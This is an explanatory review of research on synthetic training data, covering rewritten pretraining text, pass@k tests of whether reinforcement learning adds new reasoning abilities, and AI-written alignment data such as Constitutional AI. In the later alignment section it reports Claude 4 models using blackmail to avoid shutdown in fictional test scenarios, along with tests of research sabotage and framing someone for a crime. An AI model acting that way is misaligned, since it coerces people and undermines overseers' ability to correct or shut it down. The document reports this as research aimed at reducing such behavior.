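The team's smaller experiments separate these effects better. The team trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of which were good-quality web text. The table shows the average accuracy on 14 tests for each choice of the other half.

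| Other half of the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| Low-quality web text | 45.6% |
| New web text of good quality | 46.2% |
| Short summaries of the good web text | 46.7% |
| Rewritten low-quality web text | 48.6% |
| Rewritten good web text | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Adding low-quality pages to the training data barely helped, but rewriting the pages before adding them raised accuracy by 3 points. Rewriting text that the model was already training on also helped much more than adding new text. On these tests, how the text was written mattered more than additional facts. Models learn more per token from summaries, and many rewritten formats resemble the test questions.

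However, the generators had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could have added knowledge of their own. The team raises this problem for another experiment, in which an 8-billion-parameter model wrote continuations of the web texts. The continuations worked as well as new web text, at 46.2%, perhaps because the model knew things the original texts did not contain.

### When real text is scarce

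In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) extended rewriting with a method called SynPro. They gave models only a tenth of the real text normally suited to their size. A 1-billion-parameter generator rephrased each document and also turned it into questions, comparisons and other exercises.

Reinforcement learning rewarded the generator for good writing, faithfulness to the document and usefulness to the student. To estimate how useful a text x would be, Yu and Xiong briefly trained a copy of the student on a separate set of tasks and measured how much this lowered its loss on x:

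usefulness(x) = L(x|M) − L(x|M′),

where M is the student and M′ the copy after the extra training. A text scores well if learning the tasks also makes the text easier to predict. Whenever the student stopped improving, the researchers updated the generator and added a new batch of synthetic text. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests.

| Student | Repeated real text | SynPro | Unlimited real text | Value of SynPro compared with repetition |
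|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% | 5.2 times |
| 1.1 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 3.7 times |
| 2 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% | 3.4 times |

The last column shows how much new real text a model would need to reach the same accuracy in a single pass. For the smallest model, this was 34 billion tokens for SynPro and 6.6 billion for repetition.

On average, the two larger models trained with SynPro beat those trained on unlimited real text, but not on every kind of test. On a set of common-sense questions, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 47.3% with SynPro and 41.7% with unlimited real text. On a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored lower with SynPro, at 53.9% compared with 56.5%. Much of the advantage therefore probably came from practice with questions. Although the generator worked only from the student's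 own documents, the separate tasks, the quality ratings and the labels used to train the faithfulness checker also brought in outside information.

### What unfaithful text costs

Yu and Xiong measured the value of faithfulness by removing the reward for it. The share of the generator's exercises with correct answers that the source supported fell from 96% to 55%. For the smallest model, SynPro closed 39% of the gap between repeated and unlimited real text, down from 79% with the full set of rewards. Accuracy fell from 50.3% to 48.5%, which was still above the 46.8% from repetition. Removing the reward also changed the texts in other ways, so factual errors may not account for the whole loss.

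SBP also improved its students despite many errors. An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents from the smallest run, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The rate fell to 8.7% with more training data and 6.5% with the larger model. In one original document, a review of San Diego coffeehouses, the writer complained about the baristas at Café Lestat, but the synthetic version called them amazing.

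EntiGraph's texts were more reliable. The researchers checked 150 sentences by hand and judged about half to be subjective. The source supported 94.4% of the rest, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If sentences average 25 tokens, this implies about half a million unsupported sentences in the full 455 million tokens.

A student model can average out occasional mistakes, but a generator that misunderstands a passage may repeat the same mistake in every text it writes about that passage. This risk is higher for obscure documents, because the student has no other source to correct the mistake.

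## New abilities or more reliable old ones

Training on checked outputs clearly raises a model's first-answer accuracy. It is less clear whether the trained model can solve problems that its generator could not solve even with many attempts. AlphaZero started from random play and became far stronger, but its search kept trying moves to which the network had learned to give low probability. A language model that trains on its own accepted answers has no such search, so it can only reinforce answers it already produces.

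### Comparing pass@k curves

The usual test is to sample many answers from a model before and after training and compare pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, as k grows. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the trained model should lead at k = 1 and the original, or base, model should catch up with more attempts. If the trained model still leads at a large k, it solves problems that the base model didn't solve in that many attempts. Simple self-distillation raised pass@5 considerably, but five attempts are too few for this test.

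The base model can also overtake the trained one, as in this made-up test with two problems.

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 5% | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the first answer nine times as accurate and halved the number of problems the model can solve.

A weakness of the test is that zero successes in k attempts does not mean the probability of success is zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the statistical rule of three: if all k attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/k, with 95% confidence. For 256 attempts, that is about 1.2%.

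This makes it easy to find "new" abilities by accident. A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts and a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Researchers who select the problems a base model failed on, then test again after training, will find newly solved problems even if the training did nothing.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

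In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

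Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test.

The trained model's loss of variety was only part of the cause. When the researchers raised its sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, it still fell behind at large k.

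Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR adds no new reasoning and that the trained models' solutions were already in the base models. They have strong evidence that the first models lost coverage, but weaker evidence for this wider claim. They show that the base model gives high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked only two problems. They also found that distillation from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve, as one would expect when a teacher supplies outside information.

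### ProRL and the problems its base model never solved

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is an NVIDIA method that continues RLVR for thousands of steps on varied tasks. It penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy, which is periodically replaced. According to the summary in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026), ProRL's developers report higher pass@k at every k and solutions to problems on which the base model failed every time, including graph-coloring puzzles larger than those in the training data.

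In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a team that includes NVIDIA researchers, compared two ProRL models with their base models on each of 3,404 questions. They gave the trained and base models the same number of attempts, between 1,024 and 16,384 depending on the test.

| Model | Solved only after training | Solved only before training |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL version 1 | 36 | 163 |
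| ProRL version 2 | 48 | 175 |

The net loss is real, because luck would produce about as many gains as losses if training had changed nothing. Each individual gain is less certain, because a single success was enough to count a question as solved.

The results varied by task. On one set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both the original and trained models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the original, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30%, compared with 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried. ProRL therefore seems to have increased the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts on a few tasks, while reducing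 it overall.

### Self-training on string programs

Strozzi's own experiment used no model larger than the one being trained. Each task starts from a random program, written in a small programming language, that transforms strings such as names, dates and email addresses. The model, a version of Qwen3-4B already trained on that language, gets two input-output examples and has to write a program that also works on hidden examples. An interpreter checks the program exactly. In each of two rounds, the model trained on its own programs that had passed.

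The table shows the share of tasks solved. Each test set has 200 tasks. Programs have up to three parts in the easier set and up to four in the harder one.

| Model | Easier set, 8 attempts | Easier set, 64 attempts | Harder set, 8 attempts | Harder set, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

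Strozzi emphasizes that the trained model scored 53.0% with 8 attempts, below the base model's 68.0% with 64. By itself, this shows little, since the base model had eight times as many attempts. The comparison at 64 attempts each is more informative, and there the base model scored higher on both sets in all four independent training runs.

The base model at first solved no tasks in some categories of program, but each of those categories had only three to five test tasks. In larger samples, it solved 5% to 38% of the tasks in the same categories. Judged on the small samples alone, a rise from zero in one of these categories would have looked like a new ability.

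This result is good evidence about rejection-sampling fine-tuning, at least for one small model over two rounds, but weaker evidence about ProRL, which trains for much longer and tries to keep the model exploring. Strozzi acknowledges that the result may apply only to training with an exact checker, which can only reinforce correct programs the model already writes.

### Problems gained and lost during training

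Larger losses can hide gains in an overall score. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked for such gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the model for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts per problem in each pass. They tested it at several points on 976 separate problems, with 256 attempts per problem.

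The base model solved 711 of the test problems and failed on 265. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of the 265 and no longer solved 152 of the original 711.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how easily luck could produce such changes. If a problem's success rate has not changed and c successes occur across both tests, the chance that all of them fall in the later test is

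(256 choose c) / (512 choose c).

This probability is 50% for one success and about 3% for five. Only 3 of the 70 gained problems had five or more successes, and a few such cases among hundreds of problems could be luck. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five successes before training, so the evidence is much stronger for losses than for gains.

A plausible explanation for the losses is that training continues on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@256 on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^256, which is almost exactly 1 at p = 1/8. Once one of eight training attempts succeeds, further training on the problem can usually do little to raise pass@256, but it continues to concentrate probability on the most common solutions. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. Between training passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two of the test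 sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The researchers then trained only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. Standard RLVR would give these problems zero weight, so they used a version that makes every failed answer less likely, which shifts probability to other answers. A refined method that favors rarely solved problems raised pass@256 on a 2025 math contest from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On three larger tests, it changed pass@256 by at most 0.4 points, so it mainly prevented losses.

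Zhou (2026) studies the same pattern, called pass@k inversion, in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. Averaged over three runs, RLVR raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 on olympiad-level problems from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Zhou argues that rare solutions disappear before training can reinforce them. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight attempts contain no right answer. Those groups don't reinforce the rare solution, while training on other problems changes the weights it depends on.

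Zhou's remedy keeps the model close to its original behavior on problems where the base model fails eight times, and trains it normally on the rest. This raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%. Zhou's method treats the hardest problems almost the opposite way from Chen and colleagues' method, yet both kept pass@256 at or above the base model's. Perhaps both work because they prevent training on easier problems from erasing rare solutions.

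Zhou also reports that the damage was concentrated in problems the base model rarely solved, where pass@256 fell by 39 points. The direction is plausible, but the counts behind it are inconsistent, with 654 lost problems in this group and only 201 across all groups.

### Five steps in a row

Training a model on things it can already do may also enable it to do things it could not do before. Suppose a problem takes five steps, the model gets each step right 10% of the time, and errors are independent. The model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is about 0.26%. If training raises accuracy to 80% per step, the chance of solving it in one attempt rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

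Such training could not start from the five-step problems themselves, because almost every attempt would fail. It could start from shorter ones.

| Steps | Success rate at 10% per step | Chance of a success in eight attempts | Success rate at 80% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 57% | 80% |
| 2 | 1% | 8% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.008% | 33% |

Wang and colleagues tested this mechanism with four invented systems of algebra, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube. They used RLVR to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the tasks that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% in at least 16 of 128 attempts (12.5%), a change too large to be explained by luck. Its success rate on these tasks averaged about 60%.

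Part of the improvement may have come from learning the required answer format, since the models' average reward was near zero even on single operations when training began. The Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some operations they had mastered.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets. In an example from Wang and colleagues, training raises the success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70%, which raises the overall success rate from 0.24% to 17%. The base model would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024, but Wang and colleagues treat it as incapable on the grounds that it would fail 128 times in a row.

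Whether training has added a new ability also depends on what help the base model gets. If it gets each of five steps right 10% of the time, it needs about 50 single-step attempts on average when a checker tests each step separately, and 100,000 full attempts when the checker tests only the final answer. The trained model has learned no step that the base model could not do. But if the base model has to solve the whole problem alone within 256 attempts, it seems reasonable to call the trained model's success a new ability.

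Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that RLVR raised pass@1 from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the base model already had the knowledge. Its pass@256 of 94.5% supports that conclusion for most of the problems, but not for the 2.4 points that training added.

### When training extends a model's reach

Problems of graded difficulty probably help most because a model needs some successes to learn from, and easier problems provide them, as in the five-step example. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first measured how many attempts a model needed for each training problem. They picked 10 problems that took somewhat more than 32 attempts and 10 that were just too hard for the model to solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on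 a teacher's solutions to these problems, then ran RLVR on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. After three such rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions were an outside signal, so this result does not show that yes/no verdicts alone would have been enough.

The evidence on long training is mixed. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer a reason why it could help. Let z_v be the model's raw score for token v, π(v) the token's probability and A(v) its advantage, a measure of how well answers with that token do. Rearranged slightly, their formula for the expected change in one training step is

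E[Δz_v] = η · π(v) · (A(v) − Σ_u π(u)A(u)),

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose one way of starting a solution is common and succeeds half the time, while another is rare and succeeds 90% of the time. The common start gains faster at first, because the model chooses it far more often. Once it has nearly all the probability, it no longer does better than the average, and only the rare start still gains. Short training would therefore reduce variety, and long training could discover the better method, provided the rare start is still probable enough for the model to try it.

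Training for longer can make a model worse, as it did for Chen and colleagues. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a sharp drop on programming-contest problems when a run continued with unchanged settings. Replacing the reference copy and resetting the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, allowed further progress. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* acknowledges that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and that performance stagnated or even began to fall.

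The evidence for penalizing movement away from the original model is also mixed. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training without this penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. But when Yue and colleagues added a weak penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

ProRL trains on varied tasks, but there is little direct evidence that this variety helps a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Wu and colleagues' counts imply that ProRL version 2 solved 5.5% of the non-math questions its base model had failed and 6.6% of the math ones. Although 39 of the 48 newly solved questions were outside mathematics, the base model had also failed many more questions there, so this doesn't show that less familiar subjects offer more room for new abilities.

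### Controls for a claim of new ability

A convincing claim of new abilities needs equal numbers of attempts for the base and trained models, and a count of problems lost as well as gained. Researchers should also draw a fresh set of answers from the base model on any problem it appears unable to solve, and require more than one success from the trained model. They should repeat the training too, because a single run can mislead. In one of Strozzi's runs, the gain on the harder set grew from 3.2 points in the first round to 3.9 in the second, which looked like accelerating improvement, but across four runs the average gain fell from 5.1 points to 2.8.

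Scoring should not penalize a base model for how it presents its answers. Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was right, which raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. But guessing can inflate scores, especially on hard problems with short answers, where filter precision is low for the same reason.

In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) trained an image-capable model on mazes with solutions of up to five moves. In 512 attempts, the base model solved none of the mazes that took five or more moves, and the results were similar with 1,024. The trained model solved some longer mazes of six or seven moves, but none that took eight or more.

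This result may not show a new ability, because the base model's score of zero is suspiciously low. A program that chose five moves at random from up, down, left and right would have a 63% chance of solving a five-move maze within 1,024 attempts. The base model must have been failing in some consistent way, perhaps by misreading the images or giving answers in the wrong form, and training may have corrected that rather than taught it to plan routes. Shen and colleagues also rewarded the model for each correct move at the start of its route, which required knowing the true path and gave the model much more outside information than judging only the finished route would have.

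## Where the information comes from in AI-written alignment data

Alignment training tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing to help with a burglary without lecturing someone who is locked out of their own home. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and the model is trained to produce more responses like the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model makes the comparisons. Models also write many of the example responses. No program can check whether a refusal was too harsh, so this data lacks the kind of outside check that filters proofs and code, and any information it contains about the developers' intentions has to come from another source.

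### Constitutional AI step by step

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful responses without any human labels identifying them, so they replaced the labels with short written principles, which they called a constitution.

The first stage produces example responses:

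1. A model drafts a response to a prompt meant to provoke bad behavior, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbor's wifi.
2. The model criticizes the draft according to a random principle from a set of 16.
3. The model rewrites the draft to address the criticism. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has four revisions.
4. A pretrained model trains on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful responses.

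The second stage produces comparisons:

1. The model from the first stage writes two responses to each prompt.
2. Another model, the labeler, reads both responses and a principle from a second set of 16, and gives the probability that each response is the better one.
3. A preference model learns to score responses so that its scores reproduce these probabilities.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the first-stage model to write responses that score highly.

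Preference models usually assume that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance of preferring the first response, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Comparisons therefore show which response is better, but not whether either is good enough.

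The table shows what people contributed to the process.

| Part of the process | From models | From people |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 140,335 provocative prompts, plus almost a million of both kinds for reinforcement learning | 42,496 provocative and 135,296 ordinary prompts |
| Drafts | One per provocative prompt | Earlier helpfulness ratings, which had trained the drafting model |
| Revisions | Four per provocative prompt | 16 principles and some worked examples |
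| Comparisons of harmfulness | 182,831 | 16 more principles and some worked examples |
| Comparisons of helpfulness | None | 135,296 |

Human judgement also comes from the labeler's pretraining. In the main version, the labeler was a pretrained model with no alignment training, so it must have learned to recognize harm mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes. Bai and colleagues tested this ability on 438 pairs of responses that they had ranked themselves. When models reasoned in writing before answering, the largest ones approached the accuracy of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons.

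The student starts from a similar pretrained model, so it already has much of this knowledge. Training on the labeler's judgments mainly changes which response the student gives first.

Human judges rated the final model as more harmless than one trained on human comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the harmlessness comparisons were older, and Bai and colleagues think they had rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, the researchers told the judges to prefer responses that explained an objection over equally harmless ones that avoided the subject. The constitutional method could be designed for this standard from the start, so its advantage may come partly from more up-to-date instructions. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the AI labeler judged harm better than people did.

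### How a short text can change so much behavior

If the 32 principles average 40 tokens and each token carries about 3 bits, the constitution contains about 4,000 bits, or half a kilobyte. The labeler used it to produce 182,831 comparisons. So short a text can guide that many comparisons because it mostly selects among patterns of behavior that the model has already learned. Under one principle, for example, the labeler picks the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The principle doesn't define wisdom or politeness, so a model that had never read about such people could do little with it.

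Suppose a pretrained model can write as any of 1,024 equally likely characters, each with a fixed preference in each of 180,000 comparisons. Identifying one character takes 10 bits and determines all 180,000 preferences. A person could label every comparison by hand, but as few as ten well-chosen labels could identify the same character.

Several results fit this explanation. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles did not noticeably improve the harmlessness of the revisions, which would be expected if similar principles select the same pattern. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) reports that a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model could give useful feedback under a principle as short as "best for humanity". The model answered the question itself, criticized other answers using its own as a reference, and then chose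 between them. Its developers had already trained it on human preferences, so the principle was not its only source of information about what is best for humanity.

Developers' written standards have since become much longer. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, says it is over 35,000 tokens long. At 3 bits per token, that is about 13 kilobytes, which is still tiny compared with a model's weights but leaves room for many more distinctions.

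### Cases that the text does not settle

If four of the 1,024 characters fit the constitution equally well, the constitution doesn't settle the cases where those four disagree. By the information bound, the labeler's verdict can't give the student any information about the developers' wishes beyond what is already in the constitution and the models' weights.

Suppose a bank wants its assistant to pass every dispute involving more than $500 to a human employee. From general knowledge and a principle about wisdom, a labeler might infer that large disputes need a person, but it cannot infer the $500 threshold. It will still choose between two responses to a $600 dispute, and training will treat that choice like any other. If the bank adds one sentence stating the rule to its written standard, the labeler can get all such cases right.

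People can also add information by judging what the training has produced and correcting it. With too much training, Bai and colleagues' models became overly harsh or reassured users with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers noticed this in the responses and reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### Feedback from equal and stronger models

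Two older studies give different explanations of why AI feedback improves a model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the Google PaLM 2 models they used. They varied the source of the feedback and asked people to compare the results with a baseline that had received no reinforcement learning. The last column shows the percentage of responses that people judged harmless, which was 64% for the baseline.

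| Source of feedback | Summaries preferred to baseline | Helpful responses preferred to baseline | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| PaLM 2 L, a much larger model | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 68% | – | – |
| PaLM 2 XS, scoring responses directly | 74% | 66% | – |

The setup in the last row had no preference model. The labeler rated each response from 1 to 10 during training, and the researchers used the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeler gave each one. For helpful dialogue, the labeler was the same checkpoint as the model at the start of training.

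A stronger critic cannot explain the 66% in that experiment. The gain probably came from the rating instructions and from the model's generation–verification gap.

The small labeler agreed with human raters on only 62.7% of summary comparisons, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. If both summaries in a pair are equally likely to be preferred, each label from the small labeler provides about 0.05 bits of information about the human choice, and each label from the large one about 0.24 bits. Yet the drop in the win rate from 71% to 68% was not statistically significant. Many weak labels can together provide a good signal if their errors differ, as in a majority vote.

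Lee and colleagues tested the labelers only on pairs for which the human rater had been confident. Those pairs were probably easier, so the large labeler's 78.0% is probably less impressive than it looks next to the 73–77% agreement between human raters.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) examined open models in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. At the time, developers often trained these models on demonstrations from GPT-3.5, then on feedback from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the feedback mainly made up for weak demonstrations.

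One study compared AI feedback with training directly on AI-written responses, using the same prompts for every method. In the feedback version, a model was first trained on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts, then on GPT-4's comparisons of pairs of responses to the other 90%. Adding the feedback often raised the win rate against a fixed reference model by more than 10 percentage points compared with training on GPT-3.5's responses alone. But training on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts worked as well as the feedback version or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

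Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with 100 responses ranked by quality. A student mostly writes responses around the 40th percentile, and a teacher around the 80th. The student improves after training on 500,000 comparisons between its own responses, but it improves more by copying 500,000 of the teacher's responses, because the comparisons include hardly any responses as good as the teacher's.

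The feedback version failed to win even though the model that gave the feedback also judged the final test, which should have favored that version. This makes the result more convincing. However, the student models learned from a fixed set of pairs, whereas those of Lee and colleagues generated new responses as they improved, which gave them more opportunity to find better ones.

Both explanations can be correct. A strong model can pass on what it knows through demonstrations or verdicts, and demonstrations seem to work at least as well. A student has nothing to learn from the unselected demonstrations of a labeler no better than itself, but the labeler's verdicts can still help.

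The obvious test would compare demonstrations and feedback from weaker, equal and stronger models on the same students, with people judging the results. Neither study did this, and later work covers only parts of it. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trained a weak model on labeled examples and then used it to label a large set of comparisons, so the new labels partly reflected the judgements in the original examples. The best recent evidence about models as strong as their students comes from an experiment with demonstrations.

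### Demonstrations written from a specification

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its alignment training after Claude 4 models sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down in fictional scenarios. The models' alignment data had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, whereas in the scenarios the models acted on their own and could use tools such as email.

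The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of AI-written demonstrations. The table shows how often it misbehaved in tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical instructions while writing | about 30 million | 3% |
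| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first attempt used ordinary filtering. Claude wrote the scenarios, and a judging model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, but training on them helped only a little. Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's preference model worked even worse. A labeler cannot add a distinction it has not learned, and Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model did worse because it, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of what appropriate behavior looks like in such situations.

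For the next version, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote, such as to be transparent and respect established rules. The resulting responses explained the ethical reasons for the choice more often. The researchers removed the instructions before training, and the student models learned to behave this way without them.

The advice data worked best for its size, although it looked least like the test. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question based on a section of the constitution, revised the question and drafted an answer. It was then given the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to follow that section more closely. Without this rewrite, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Leaving out the revision of the question made little difference.

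Claude Sonnet 4 was both generator and student here, so a stronger teacher cannot explain the result. The constitution is the most likely source of the improvement, but the final step also gave the model a second attempt at its answer. A control in which the model rewrote its answers without the constitution would show how much the constitution contributed.

The type of data also affected how well the improvement carried over to other situations. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better than the models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The production model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved much more often in very different situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.

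Kutasov and colleagues also varied the setting of their reinforcement learning by adding tool descriptions and more complex background instructions to ordinary chat tasks. The tools were of no use for these tasks, but the model still showed a small, significant improvement on the tests. The additions contained hardly any new information about values, so they probably taught the model to apply more widely what it had learned in chat.

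### Synthetic documents about values

Developers can also change which patterns a model learns in pretraining, before alignment training selects among them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

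Kutasov and colleagues have a similar explanation for the blackmail. They think that when Claude's alignment training didn't cover a situation, Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining, including those from science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in one of the scenarios when the AI had a different name.

To change these expectations, the researchers had models write documents about the constitution and stories in which an AI follows it. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In one experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Some of these stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, but the researchers don't know whether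 those themes mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

The added information again comes from the source document being rewritten, because the constitution contains facts about Claude's intended character that the model could not have known. Form also mattered here, as models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from questions and answers with the same information. Models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about the constitution also tended to resort to blackmail less. However, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had learned about the character without fully adopting it.

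The benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning in a smaller model, but that training also targeted harmlessness. Long training on unrelated tasks would be a harder test. Anthropic did not run that test in this work or in a related project where AI agents proposed fixes for ten alignment failures.

### Doing without a proof checker

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, distinguishes between feedback from an environment and feedback from AI evaluators. A unit test provides environmental feedback, since a computer runs it and gets the same result whoever wrote the program. A written principle needs interpretation, and when a model interprets it, the verdict depends on the same kind of knowledge that produced the response.

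Developers can make the principle more precise by giving the AI grader a rubric, a detailed list of what to reward. Lee and colleagues compared a short prompt asking for the better response with detailed rating instructions. The detailed instructions raised agreement with human raters from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries and from 69.4% to 70.1% on harmlessness, but lowered it from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpfulness. A rubric adds little when the grader has already learned what people usually mean by a good summary. It should add much more when the standard is unusual, like the bank's $500 rule.

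A grader's errors are also harder to measure when it judges values. A mathematician can work out the filter precision of a faulty answer checker by comparing its verdicts with the correct answers. For values, the usual reference is human judgement, and people often disagree.

The purpose of human judgement also matters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people who compare responses. They can extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, provide evidence about facts or community opinion, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. An AI labeler with a good specification seems well suited to extending the designers' judgement. It can also provide some evidence about public opinion, to the extent that its training text reflects that opinion. But Coyne's argument for authority depends on a random or representative selection of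 people, and a model is not a member of the public. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their principles ad hoc and think a larger group should develop such principles in future.

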